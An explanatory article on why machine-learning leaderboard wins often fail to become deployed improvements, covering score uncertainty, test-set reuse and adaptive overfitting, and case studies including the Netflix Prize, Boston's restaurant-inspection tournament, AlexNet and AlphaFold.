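# Why leaderboard gains often fail to become deployed improvements

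## What a leaderboard score is and what deployment adds

Machine-learning researchers usually compare methods by running them on the same test and ranking the scores. A leaderboard is a public version of this ranking. Companies quote their leaderboard results when they launch models, and some sponsors pay prizes for first place. But a method can top a leaderboard and never be deployed, or be deployed and make little difference to users.

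The Netflix Prize is the best-known case. *Box office boffo for brainiacs* (Copeland, 2009) reported that Reed Hastings, chief executive of the film-rental company Netflix, awarded $1 million in September 2009 to a seven-man team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos. The team had improved the company's recommendation algorithm by 10%. Netflix never used the winning entry, according to Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won The Netflix $1 Million* (2012).

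What besides a higher score must be true for a better leaderboard entry to make a better product? A leaderboard gain is a rise in a method's score on a shared test over the best earlier entry. A deployed improvement is a change for the better in what a system achieves in real use, after subtracting its costs.

### How a shared test works

A benchmark, or shared test, has four parts: a learning problem, a standard dataset split in two, a metric and a public leaderboard (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025). *The Benchmarking Epistemology* illustrates them with MNIST, a classic test of handwriting recognition in which the problem is to name the digit in a small grayscale image. Entrants build their models on one portion of the images, the training data. The rest form the test set, or holdout, and are used only for scoring. The metric is accuracy, the share of test images that a model labels correctly.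 Current methods reach about 99.87%, so MNIST no longer separates good methods from each other.

The split exists because a model can memorize its training examples, while its builders want to know how it will do on new ones. Write ℓ(f(x), y) for the penalty when model f predicts f(x) and the right answer is y. If the metric is accuracy, the penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Scoring the model on n test examples yields the average penalty

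R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

which estimates R(f), the expected penalty on a fresh example from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together make the estimate sound. The model must not depend on the test data, the test examples must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them.

Competition makes it harder to keep models independent of the test set, because entrants see their scores and try again. Test-set reuse means scoring many successive models on the same test set and choosing among them by the result. It can lead to adaptive overfitting, where a score exceeds true performance because earlier results on that test set guided later choices.

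Kaggle, the most widely used competition platform, guards against this with two leaderboards, as *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) describes. Kaggle randomly divides the test set into a public and a private part and releases all of it without the answers. Entrants submit predictions for every example and should not know which part an example belongs to. During the contest, the public leaderboard shows scores on the public part only. When the contest closes, Kaggle reveals the scores on the private part, which decide the winner. According to a Kaggle handbook published by Packt, entrants usually nominate two of their submissions before the close, so they cannot pick their best entry after seeing the private results.

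### How much of a score is chance

Even an untouched test set is only a sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger pool of possible questions. Another draw would have produced a somewhat different score, and the standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly,

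standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

A model that scores 80% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 77.5% to 82.5%. The gap between two such models has a larger standard error, about 1.8 points (the square root of the sum of the two squared errors), so a half-point lead is weak evidence that the leader is better. At this level of accuracy, each model would need to answer nearly 50,000 questions before a half-point lead reached 1.96 standard errors.

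That calculation treats the two models as having answered separate sets of questions. On a leaderboard they normally answer the same ones, and Miller recommends comparing them question by question. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so some of the random variation cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap drops from 1.8 points to about 1.3, which is still far too large to distinguish a half-point lead from chance.

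Other tests are less precise than their size suggests. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and questions about the same passage are not independent. Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points for an Anthropic model on DROP when treating the questions as independent, and 1.34 points after accounting for the grouping by passage.

A longer test makes it easier to tell models apart, but even a long one can fail to separate models with close scores. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalyzed a 2024 table of nine language models on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not statistically significant, including the 0.8 points between the top two, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, which would pass the usual significance threshold if these were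 the only two models compared. It fails after a correction for the 36 pairwise comparisons among nine models, because with that many comparisons a few gaps will look large by chance. Chandrahas had only the models' total scores, and comparing their answers question by question might show that some of the three gaps are significant.

All of this concerns one source of error, chance in which questions were chosen for the test. A score can be precise to a fraction of a point and still be a poor predictor of how well the model will do for users who ask different kinds of questions.

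### The four steps from a gain to an improvement

Suppose a shared test consists of 1,000 photographs of tomato leaves, and the task is to name the disease. A new method scores four points higher than the best earlier entry, and a company considers using it in an app for growers. The gain will carry over to the app only if four conditions hold.

1. The gain must hold on fresh data of the same kind. Perhaps the team tried 300 variants on the same 1,000 photographs and entered the best. On another 1,000 photographs from the same collection, the lead disappears.
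2. The gain must hold where people use the system. Perhaps a research station took the test photographs in daylight against white card. Growers take theirs at dusk, with wet leaves and a thumb in the frame, and on those the new method does no better than the old one.
3. The gain must improve the outcome that matters. Perhaps the method does name diseases more accurately in growers' own photographs, but only for diseases that growers treat with the same fungicide anyway. They lose as many plants as before.
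4. The gain must be worth its cost. Perhaps growers do save plants, worth $20,000 a year. The method runs twelve models on every photograph, and the extra servers and maintenance cost $90,000.

Losses at the four steps compound. If 70% of gains survived each step, independently of the others, only about a quarter would survive all four. Leaderboard gains could therefore fail often even if no single step stops most of them.

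Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a similar series of inferences, from the score to new data, then to other tests, to the real task and finally to a decision. They borrow a comparison from the validity theorist Michael Kane, who likened such inferences to the spans of a bridge, since the failure of one can be enough to undermine the conclusion, however solid the rest.

When a gain is lost at step 2, the usual cause is distribution shift, a difference between the test data and the data the model receives in use. Shift often lowers every method's score, but that may not change which method is better. If the old leaf classifier falls from 80% to 65% on growers' photographs and the new one falls from 84% to 69%, the gain is still four percentage points.

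Step 3 marks the limit of an offline score, which is computed on stored data without showing the system to users. The standard way past that limit is an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version of a product and compares outcomes. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the version. For the leaf app, the company would compare how many plants survived in the two groups of growers.

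Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is named after. ImageNet, the image-recognition test behind much of the progress of the 2010s, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, and its best-known contest counted an answer as correct if the right label was among five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka illustrate the odd results this can produce with a picture labeled "miniature schnauzer". The guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan count as correct, while two other breeds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign count as wrong, even if the picture shows a dog sitting on a street.

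Predictive validity is the degree to which scores or ranks on a test predict results outside it. A test with weak construct validity can still have strong predictive validity. For example, despite the schnauzer problem, models that rank high on ImageNet also tend to rank high on other image-classification tests.

### What leaderboards are good for

In 1966 the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system over one summer, and AI researchers kept making similarly ambitious promises without keeping them. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the US defense research agency DARPA, a main funder, could not tell whether anyone was making progress. In the late 1980s it turned to concrete problems with public training data and hidden test data. Shared tests spread because they gave funders a common measure of progress, and the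 leaderboard began as a way to decide whom to fund.

The statistician David Donoho argues in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) that contests repeatedly took fields such as face, fingerprint and voice recognition from poor to human-level performance, well before deep learning arrived. This is partly because entrants can quickly adjust a model, submit it, see the score and try again. Donoho adds that entrants must also share their data and code. Some DARPA contests let entrants keep their methods secret, so rivals learned who had won but not necessarily how.

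An outside referee also removes the temptation to report only the best run. Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*, trained the same small neural network 1,000 times to fit a simple curve, changing only the random starting point, and then tested it partly outside the range of its training data. The error ranged from about 29 to 185 and averaged about 67. A researcher who graded their own work and reported the best run would publish an error less than half the average. For this reason, Kutz and colleagues want the physical sciences, where self-grading is common, to adopt hidden test sets.

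Being able to compare models quickly matters as much as comparing them fairly. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt recalls how model builders tried out designs on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and scaled up only the promising ones to ImageNet, so they could discard bad ideas with little computing. This worked because models rank in largely the same order on both tests, although researchers confirmed that only afterwards. Hardt accepts nearly all the critics' objections, including gaming and poor transfer to the real world, but still concludes that benchmarks drove the field forward. Hardt values benchmarks for their rankings, since accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar datasets. Hardt is less confident about language models. Their makers train them on different and often unknown data, so a worse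 model may rank higher just because its training prepared it better for the test.

A shared test can also show that existing methods predict an outcome poorly, which no single team could show convincingly. The Fragile Families Challenge of 2017 drew 160 entries that predicted how teenagers' lives had turned out, using a 15-year survey of more than 4,200 families. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the best score was 0.23 for predicting material hardship and 0.03 for predicting a layoff, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect. A method can therefore rank first and still be too weak to use.

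These arguments are persuasive about research progress over years and across many methods. The winning error rate on ImageNet fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, too large a drop to be a sampling accident. But these arguments are much less helpful to a company deciding whether to replace a working system with an entry that scores one point higher. Fast rejection also has a drawback. Kutz and colleagues complain that mainstream machine learning has dismissed algorithms over fractions of a percentage point, and observe that a new idea can rarely compete immediately with one that has had two decades of development.

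### Which evidence can test which step

Better test sets can settle only some of the four steps. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about medical chatbots. Researchers can check from conversations alone whether patients' messages are written like the test questions, and can repair the benchmark if they aren't. But they need behavioral experiments or clinical trials to find out whether patients act on the advice and get better, because that depends on behavior outside the conversation. Leaderboards in general have the same limit. Stored data can test step 1 and much of step 2, but step 3 requires observing people and step 4 requires accounts.

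| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | Steps it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Case histories | Trace what sponsors did with winning entries | All four, but one case at a time and often in the sponsor's own telling |
| Statistical theory | Derive how far reuse can inflate a score | Step 1, mostly as a worst case |
| Re-tests on fresh data | Collect a new test set and score old models on it | Step 1, and part of step 2 where the new data differ |
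| Leaderboard audits | Examine who submitted what, how often, and after what training | Step 1 |
| A/B tests | Randomize users of a live product | Steps 2 and 3 together |
| Trials with users | Compare people working with and without the system | Steps 2 and 3 together |
| Cost accounts | Add up engineering, computing and maintenance | Step 4 |

Safety tests for AI systems must pass the same steps, but step 3 is harder because the outcome that matters may be a rare and serious accident. Nobody can responsibly run an A/B test until one happens.

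## Winning methods that went unused, and some that were adopted

Netflix never used the entry that won its million-dollar Netflix Prize, but it did add two methods from an earlier round of the contest to its product, where they were still running years later. Focusing only on the unused entry, as people usually do, leaves unexplained why Netflix kept those two methods and left out the rest.

### The contest and its winner

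Netflix opened the contest in October 2006 by releasing about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, that some 480,000 customers had given to 17,770 films. Entrants had to predict another 2.8 million ratings, which the company withheld. Netflix split these at random into two almost equal halves (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012, *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*). The public leaderboard showed scores on one half (the "quiz set"), and scores on the other (the "test set") decided the prize, as on Kaggle. Each team could upload predictions once a day, according to Caltech's *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, a contestant's account.

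The metric was root mean squared error, or RMSE. If r̂ᵢ is the predicted rating, rᵢ the true one and n the number of ratings, then

RMSE = √((1/n) Σ (r̂ᵢ − rᵢ)²).

RMSE is measured in stars, and lower is better. Squaring the errors gives large misses extra weight. Four predictions that miss by 0, 0, 0 and 2 stars are off by half a star on average, but their RMSE is 1.

Predicting each film's average rating gave an RMSE of 1.0540 on the quiz set. Netflix's system, Cinematch, scored 0.9514 on the quiz set and 0.9525 on the test set. To win the million dollars, a team needed a test-set RMSE of 0.8572 or lower. This threshold was 10% below Cinematch's score, a difference of less than a tenth of a star.

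The version of Cinematch that entrants had to beat was also weaker than the one customers used. Feuerverger and colleagues note that Cinematch normally used other information about customers, which made its predictions substantially more accurate, and that Netflix trained the contest version without it. A 10% gain over the contest's baseline was therefore probably a smaller gain over the real product.

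Netflix also offered $50,000 Progress Prizes. A team called BellKor won the first in 2007, with an improvement of 8.43%. *Netflix* (2007), a blog post from that December, quotes the team describing its entry as a blend of 107 individual results, with an RMSE of 0.8712. A method like this, which combines the predictions of several models, is called an ensemble. BellKor reported spending more than 2,000 hours on it, roughly a year of full-time work for one person.

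The contest ended on July 26, 2009. BellKor had by then merged with two other teams to form BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, whose last entry scored 0.8554 on the quiz set and 0.8567 on the test set, 10.06% better than Cinematch. Twenty minutes later a rival group, The Ensemble, submitted an entry that scored slightly better on the quiz set, at 0.8553. On the test set the two entries scored 0.856704 and 0.856714, but the rules counted only four decimal places, so they tied at 0.8567 and the prize went to the earlier submission.

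The winner's gain held on fresh data of the same kind, which is the first of the four steps from score to use. More than 40,000 teams took part, according to Netflix (2009), the press release that announced the award. The leading teams had almost three years of feedback from the quiz set but none from the test set, yet the winner's lead over Cinematch was almost the same on both, at 0.0960 on the quiz set and 0.0958 on the test set. The reasons it went unused must therefore lie in the later steps.

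### The two methods that Netflix kept

BellKor handed over its source code in 2007. Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, who worked on recommendations at Netflix, explain in *Netflix Recommendations* (2012) that the company's engineers picked out the two best-performing of the 107 components, matrix factorization and a restricted Boltzmann machine.

Matrix factorization gives every customer and every film a short list of numbers. It predicts a rating from how well the two lists match:

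predicted rating = baseline + p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₖqₖ,

where the baseline reflects how generous the customer is and how popular the film is, the p's belong to the customer and the q's to the film. One of the q's might turn out to track how violent a film is, and the matching p how much the customer likes violence. Nobody assigns these meanings. The algorithm starts from arbitrary numbers, runs through the known ratings again and again, and adjusts the lists a little each time to reduce the error. A contestant who used the name Simon Funk published a simple way of doing this early in the contest, and many others built on it.

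A restricted Boltzmann machine is a neural network with two layers, one for a customer's ratings and one made of hidden on-off units. Training links each hidden unit to some pattern in the ratings. To fill in a missing rating, the network estimates which hidden units the customer's known ratings are likely to switch on, then predicts the rating that best fits those units.

Matrix factorization alone had an RMSE of 0.8914, the restricted Boltzmann machine 0.8990, and a weighted blend of the two about 0.88. Feuerverger and colleagues identify 0.8914 as a quiz-set score, so it is most naturally compared with the quiz-set scores of Cinematch and the winner.

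| System | RMSE | Reduction from Cinematch | Share of the winner's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinematch, contest version | 0.9514 | | |
| Restricted Boltzmann machine | 0.8990 | 5.5% | 55% |
| Matrix factorization | 0.8914 | 6.3% | 63% |
| Blend of these two | about 0.88 | 7.5% | 74% |
| 2007 Progress Prize winner, 107 results | 0.8712 | 8.4% | 84% |
| 2009 winner, hundreds of models | 0.8554 | 10.1% | 100% |

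The two methods together thus delivered about three quarters of the final reduction in error:

(0.9514 − 0.88) / (0.9514 − 0.8554) = 0.0714 / 0.0960 ≈ 74%.

The test-set scores for Cinematch and the winner give a share of 76%. Netflix reported 0.88 to only two decimals, so the true share could be between 69% and 80%. The other 105 results in the 2007 blend added about nine percentage points, and two more years of work by the strongest teams added the last 16.

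Some of this flattening follows from the arithmetic of averaging. Suppose N methods are equally accurate, with mean squared error s², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The mean squared error of their plain average is then

s² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

Averaging can remove at most s²(1 − ρ), however many methods a team adds. Averaging two methods achieves half of that reduction, and averaging ten achieves 90%. The Netflix figures imply that the two methods' errors had a correlation above 0.9, so averaging more methods could remove little more. The final entry did better than this formula allows because contestants also invented better individual models and learned how to weight them.

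Even the two chosen methods needed work before Netflix could use them. BellKor had built them for 100 million ratings, but Netflix had more than 5 billion, and the methods could not adapt as members added new ratings. Engineers solved both problems and put the blend into production, where it was still part of the recommendation system in 2012. Amatriain and Basilico give the methods' scores but no measured effect on what members watched or how long they stayed subscribed. The methods plausibly improved the service, but the published evidence for this is an offline score.

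### Why the final ensemble stayed out

The 10% gain cited in most accounts of the Netflix Prize is measured against the Cinematch of 2006, which Netflix had improved by 2009. Netflix already had the two-method blend by then, so moving to the winning ensemble would have lowered the error by (0.88 − 0.8554)/0.88, or 2.8%. The real margin may have been smaller, since Netflix had already adopted innovations from the winners of the 2007 and 2008 Progress Prizes, according to the 2009 press release.

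Amatriain and Basilico give two reasons for stopping there. One is cost, the fourth step. Netflix tested some of the newer methods offline and concluded that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort". Amatriain and Basilico put no figure on the effort or on the value of the accuracy. Because the test was offline, nobody knows whether members would have watched more, or canceled less, with the full ensemble.

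The other reason is that the business had changed. In 2006 Netflix mailed DVDs. Customers chose films days before watching them, and they chose carefully because an exchange took more than a day. A star rating was the main sign that anyone had watched the disc. The contest's ratings stopped in December 2005, before streaming began in 2007. Streaming customers wanted something to watch immediately and could give up on a film after five minutes, and Netflix could see when they did. Predicting how many stars a customer would give a film became less useful than predicting whether the customer would start it that night and keep watching.

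*The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) shows how much the product had changed. Several algorithms chose and ordered the videos on its homepage, which had about 40 rows of up to 75 videos each. Members tended to lose interest after looking for 60 to 90 seconds. RMSE is poorly suited to that situation because it gives the same weight to an error about a film that would never appear on the screen as to an equal error about the best candidate for the evening. For the row of top picks, Netflix instead used metrics that count only the top of the list.

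In 2015, Netflix still used the contest's algorithms to predict the star rating it could show beside a title, along with the synopsis and any awards. The algorithms had once been the center of the recommendation system, but by then they supplied one piece of information about a film. Netflix removed the stars as well in 2017, when its *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* announced a simpler choice between thumbs up and thumbs down.

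The contest covered members who had rated 50 or more other films on average, but Netflix also wanted to predict the tastes of people who rated films rarely or never. At the award ceremony, it announced a second million-dollar contest to do this using details such as age, gender and ZIP code. It later canceled that contest for fear of legal consequences, after researchers argued that someone might be able to identify individual customers in supposedly anonymous data.

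It is hard to say which reason mattered more, because both were reasons not to deploy and Netflix never had to choose between them. A company that still depended on star ratings might have found a 2.8% gain worth the effort. Even a much larger gain in predicting stars might have been of little use to a streaming service.

The prize also had benefits beyond the code that was deployed. The rules required winners to publish their methods, and the team kept the right to license its work to other companies. According to course notes from the University of Edinburgh, many researchers doubted that restricted Boltzmann machines were any good until an independent contest showed that they worked.

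### Boston's restaurant inspections

Boston is a rare case in which a sponsor tried a prize-winning method in daily work while researchers recorded what happened. The city's inspectors check restaurants for hygiene violations but cannot visit them all as often as they should. In *Crowdsourcing City Government*, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2016) describe a tournament they ran with the city, the review site Yelp and the contest platform DrivenData. Entrants received records of 34,879 past inspections, along with Yelp reviews of the restaurants, and had to predict how many violations inspectors would find. A minor violation counted as one point, a major one as two and a severe one as five.

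More than 700 people signed up for the contest, which had a first prize of $3,000, and 23 of them submitted a total of 36 final algorithms. Over the next six weeks, inspectors visited 364 restaurants in their usual way, and the algorithms that had best predicted the results won. Nobody could have tuned an entry to this test set, because it did not exist when the contest closed.

The winning entry averaged two models. One was a random forest, which combines many decision trees built on random portions of the data. The other builds its trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. The runner-up used a random forest alone. The inspectors found violations worth 3,604 points in their six weeks. Glaeser and colleagues estimated that the same number of visits would have yielded 5,406 points if the winning algorithm had chosen the restaurants, and 4,756 if the runner-up had. These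 two figures are projections, because nobody had inspected many of the restaurants the algorithms would have picked.

Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2019) report in *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* that city officials chose the second-place entry because it was much easier to run in-house, giving up some predicted accuracy for lower cost, as Netflix had. From February 1 to March 25, 2016, inspectors received lists of restaurants that mixed the top choices of three methods in random order: the inspectors' own ranking, the random forest, and a very simple data-driven method that ranked restaurants by their average number of violations in past inspections.

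*Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022), a later analysis, gives the most detailed results. Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked highly averaged 6.8 points. Those that only the random forest had picked averaged about 5.0 points more, and those that only the simple average had picked averaged about 4.9 more. Both methods therefore predicted violations far better than the inspectors did, and the prize-winning random forest had no visible advantage over the simple average. The comparison between the two methods is weak, however, because it rests on 29 restaurants for one and 28 for the other. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3.8 to 4.1 points, so either method could still have a sizable advantage.

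The tournament's estimated gain of 30% to 50% was relative to the inspectors' usual choices. If the leaderboard had included the simple average as an entry, the winner's lead might have been much smaller.

The larger problem was that inspectors mostly did not follow the lists. They visited 58% of the restaurants that only they had ranked in their top 20, but only 27% of the random forest's picks and 29% of the simple average's. The better predictions changed too few visits to do much good. Dislike of algorithms probably doesn't explain this, because the city told inspectors only that its data team had added restaurants to their lists. Inspectors said that the lists ignored travel distance, but the researchers found that a recommended restaurant was often closer than the one an inspector visited next. The inspectors' own choices were also not clearly better at catching overdue restaurants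 or serious violations.

Kim, Glaeser and colleagues judge the inspectors a little less harshly in the published version, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (2023). They accept that inspectors overrode recommendations partly to serve the department's other goals, though without improving outcomes overall. The city kept experimenting with such targeting for a few years and then dropped it.

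Even full compliance would not have shown whether the algorithms helped prevent illness, which is the purpose of inspections, because nobody measured illness. Past violation counts may also partly reflect how strict the inspector was. The 2019 paper also reports that both algorithms sent inspectors to restaurants with ethnic cuisine more often than the inspectors' own rankings did, which a city may have good reasons to avoid.

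### Two wins that users adopted quickly

In the 2012 ImageNet contest, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the neural network now known as AlexNet. Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), reports an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the second-best entry.

*Improving Photo Search* (2013), by Google's Chuck Rosenberg, describes how the company's engineers built similar networks and evaluated them on Google's own test set, where average precision was about double that of the other approaches they had tried. They retrained the network on about 2,000 categories taken from labels that were popular in users' photo collections. Google then bought the rights to the technology and launched a search feature for personal photos a little over six months later. Before committing, its engineers had checked the second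 step, whether a gain holds where people use the system.

AlexNet's winning score also came from an ensemble. The Toronto team averaged seven networks to reach an error rate of 15.3%. A single network reached 18.2%, compared with the runner-up's 26.2%, so it accounted for about 73% of the winning lead. Two methods accounted for a similar share of the gain in the Netflix Prize. In both contests, a small part of the winning ensemble produced most of the gain, and companies adopted that part. The usual contrast between AlexNet as a usable model and the Netflix winner as an unusable ensemble is therefore overdrawn. AlexNet differed in that a single network beat the runner-up by eight percentage points. The team had trained that network in under a week on two graphics cards made for video games.

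AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, won the 2020 round of the CASP contest. The organizers choose proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published, and entrants predict those shapes from the proteins' chemical sequences. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports a median error in backbone position of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms), compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next-best entrant.

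DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 2 in July 2021, along with a free database of more than 350,000 predicted protein structures. A year later the database held over 200 million. When the Nobel committee honored the work in 2024, it reported more than two million users in 190 countries. Here too, the developers dropped part of the method they had used in the contest. At CASP, the network had averaged over several random samples of its input for each protein. The team later found it about as accurate without this step and switched it off for most uses.

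CASP's metric was also unusually close to what biologists wanted. Determining a protein's shape in the laboratory can take months or years, and a prediction accurate to the width of an atom can often replace that work or speed it up. AlphaFold also gives a confidence score for each part of a structure, so biologists can tell which parts to rely on. The number of users is good evidence that researchers find the structures useful, but it doesn't measure how much the predictions have helped medicine.

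### What separated the adopted wins from the others

AlexNet and AlphaFold, which were both adopted, won by large margins over anything then in use. The Netflix ensemble improved on the system Netflix was already running by 2.8%. AlexNet and AlphaFold were also simpler to operate, and both did something close to what users wanted, while the ensemble predicted star ratings, which were becoming less important to Netflix. Winning methods may spread when the gain is large, the method is simple to operate and its output is close to what users want.

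Boston doesn't fit that rule. Its predicted gain was large, the chosen method was a single model that the city could run itself, and finding violations is an inspector's main task, yet the program ended. Boston lacked direct control over how its predictions were used. To change its inspections, the city had to persuade 20 to 30 inspectors to drive somewhere else, whereas Google could change photo search results on its own servers. The two methods that Netflix adopted are an exception in the other direction. Their gain of 7.5% was modest next to AlexNet's, and they still needed substantial engineering. They were worth that work because Netflix at the time relied heavily on predicted ratings and could show members better ones without asking anyone to change how they worked.

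A more recent winning system was at first too slow for everyday use. In July 2025 a version of Google's Gemini model with a reasoning mode called Deep Think solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. On August 1, Google released a faster variant of Deep Think to subscribers on its most expensive plan. This variant reached only bronze level on the same problems in Google's own evaluation. The gold-medal version could spend hours on a hard problem, and few paying customers would wait that long, so Google gave it only to a small group of mathematicians and academics. Unlike the Netflix ensemble, it still had a purpose, and companies can often make such systems faster.

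### Which cases get told

Part of the Netflix story disappeared as people repeated it. Techdirt's 2012 headline was about the algorithm that Netflix never implemented, but the article explained that the company had used earlier code from the contest. A later BGR headline, *Netflix Paid $1 Million For A Recommendation Algorithm It Never Used*, mentions only the waste. It is accurate about the winning entry, but a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the contest produced nothing useful.

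Retelling also distorts which cases people hear about. Suppose sponsors adopted nine of every ten winning entries, but journalists were 20 times as likely to write about an unused winner as about an adopted one. More than two thirds of the stories would still be about unused winners. AlexNet and AlphaFold are examples of the opposite bias, since they are famous because they succeeded. Hardly anyone writes about a contest whose winner slightly improved a company's warehouse software.

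Most of these accounts also come from the people involved. Netflix employees explained Netflix's decision, and a Google employee described Google's success. They knew details that outsiders couldn't, such as the need to handle 5 billion ratings, and those details make the mechanisms believable. But neither company had much reason to publish a decision it regretted.

For the 2022 paper, the Boston researchers contacted inspection departments in the 100 largest US cities and interviewed 29, which covered 37 cities. Seven used data-driven methods to guide inspections, and two had run pilots with rich outside data and more sophisticated analysis. Every department that had tried a sophisticated approach had since gone back to a simpler one. This pattern is consistent with Boston's experience, but it rests on very few pilots and on departments that were willing to talk, and the interviews were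 not specifically about contest winners. To learn how often winning methods reach users, someone would have to list contests before knowing what became of the winners, then follow all the winners for several years.

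## The mathematics of reusing a test set

The Netflix Prize winner's improvement over Netflix's own system held up on fresh ratings after almost three years of feedback from the quiz set, but it might not have. Entrants who use each score to plan their next submission can, in the worst case, push the reported accuracy far above the true accuracy. The size of this gap depends on the size of the test set, the number of submissions and, most of all, whether entrants chose their models before or after seeing any scores.

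### Models chosen in advance

Suppose that k teams each seal a model in an envelope, and the host then scores every model on the same n test examples. For any one model, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the score misses the true accuracy by more than ε:

P(|score − true accuracy| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε²n).

The chance that at least one of the k scores misses by that much is no greater than the k separate chances added together, which come to 2k exp(−2ε²n). Statisticians call this step the union bound. Setting the sum equal to a small probability d and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − d, every score lies within

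ε = √(ln(2k/d) / (2n))

of the truth. With 10,000 test examples, 1,000 models and d = 0.05, ln(2k/d) is about 10.6, so ε is √(10.6/20,000), or about 2.3 percentage points. One model alone would have a margin of 1.4 points, and a million models would have a margin of only 3.0, because k enters through its logarithm.

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues did a sharper calculation for ImageNet, using 50,000 test images. They found a 95% probability that 257,397 models, each with a true accuracy of 75.6%, would all score within one percentage point of that accuracy. A test set of this size can therefore accurately score hundreds of thousands of models, provided that nobody used its scores to choose them.

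Kaggle's private leaderboard meets this condition, because entrants choose their final submissions before they see any private scores. If 1,000 teams choose two entries each, all 2,000 scores on 10,000 private examples should be within about 2.4 points of their true values. The condition no longer holds once the results come out, since anyone can then use them to design the next model.

### Reporting the best of several variants

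Even when every model is fixed in advance, the top score is usually too high. Suppose a company builds 27 variants of a model that are all equally good, tests them all and publishes only the best result. Each score equals the true accuracy plus a chance error, so the company publishes the score with the luckiest error.

If the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the expected excess is the standard error times a factor that depends only on how many variants there are. The factor is 0.56 for two variants, 1.5 for ten, 2.0 for 27, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. A model that answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the best of 27 such variants would score about 82.5% on average. Some developers have tested many private variants in this way on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes.

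Variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect. If the errors of any two variants have correlation ρ, the expected excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. Picking the top scorer is still sensible if the variants differ in quality. The company only needs to score the chosen variant again on fresh questions before quoting a number.

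*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that this kind of selection would cause errors even if every round of testing used new data. Standard statistical corrections can account for this selection by counting the tests, but they fail when developers use earlier results from the same test set to design later models.

### When each model depends on earlier scores

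*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies what happens when entrants see each score before they build the next model. Suppose a team submits model A, planning to refine it if it scores above 80% and to switch to model B otherwise. The test examples then help decide what the team submits second. The team will submit only two models, but the union bound has to cover three, because the second could be either B or the refined A.

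The number of possibilities grows very quickly. Mania and colleagues note that a score on n examples can take at most n + 1 values, and a team could respond to each value differently. By the kth submission there may be (n + 1)^(k−1) models that the team could have arrived at. Putting that number in place of k gives a margin of approximately

ε ≈ √(k ln(n + 1) / (2n)).

Now k is outside the logarithm. With 10,000 examples and 400 submissions, the margin is about 43 points, which is too wide to be useful. For 400 models chosen in advance, it is 2.2 points.

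Blum and Hardt also give an attack that produces an error proportional to √(k/n) on a yes-or-no test. The worst-case error therefore does grow as the bound allows, apart from the logarithmic factor. The weak guarantee alone doesn't prove this, because the bound might be loose.

### Climbing a leaderboard with random answers

The attack works even when there is nothing to learn. If coin flips decided the correct answers to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions, no method could have a true accuracy other than 50%. A slightly stronger version of the attack goes as follows.

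1. Submit 400 sets of random answers and note the scores. They average 50%, with a standard error of √(0.25/10,000), or half a percentage point.
2. Take every set that scored below 50% and flip all its answers. A set that scored 49.6% now scores 50.4%.
3. For each question, take a majority vote of the 400 sets, and submit the result.

After step 2, every set scores at or above 50%. A bell-curve variable falls, on average, about 0.8 standard errors from its mean, so the sets now average about 50.4%. On any one question, the expected number of correct votes is therefore 400 × 0.504, or about 201.6, with a standard deviation of 10. That is 1.6 votes, or 0.16 standard deviations, above half, which gives the correct answer a 56.3% chance of winning the vote. The leaderboard would show an accuracy of about 56.3%, more than 12 standard errors above the true accuracy of 50%.

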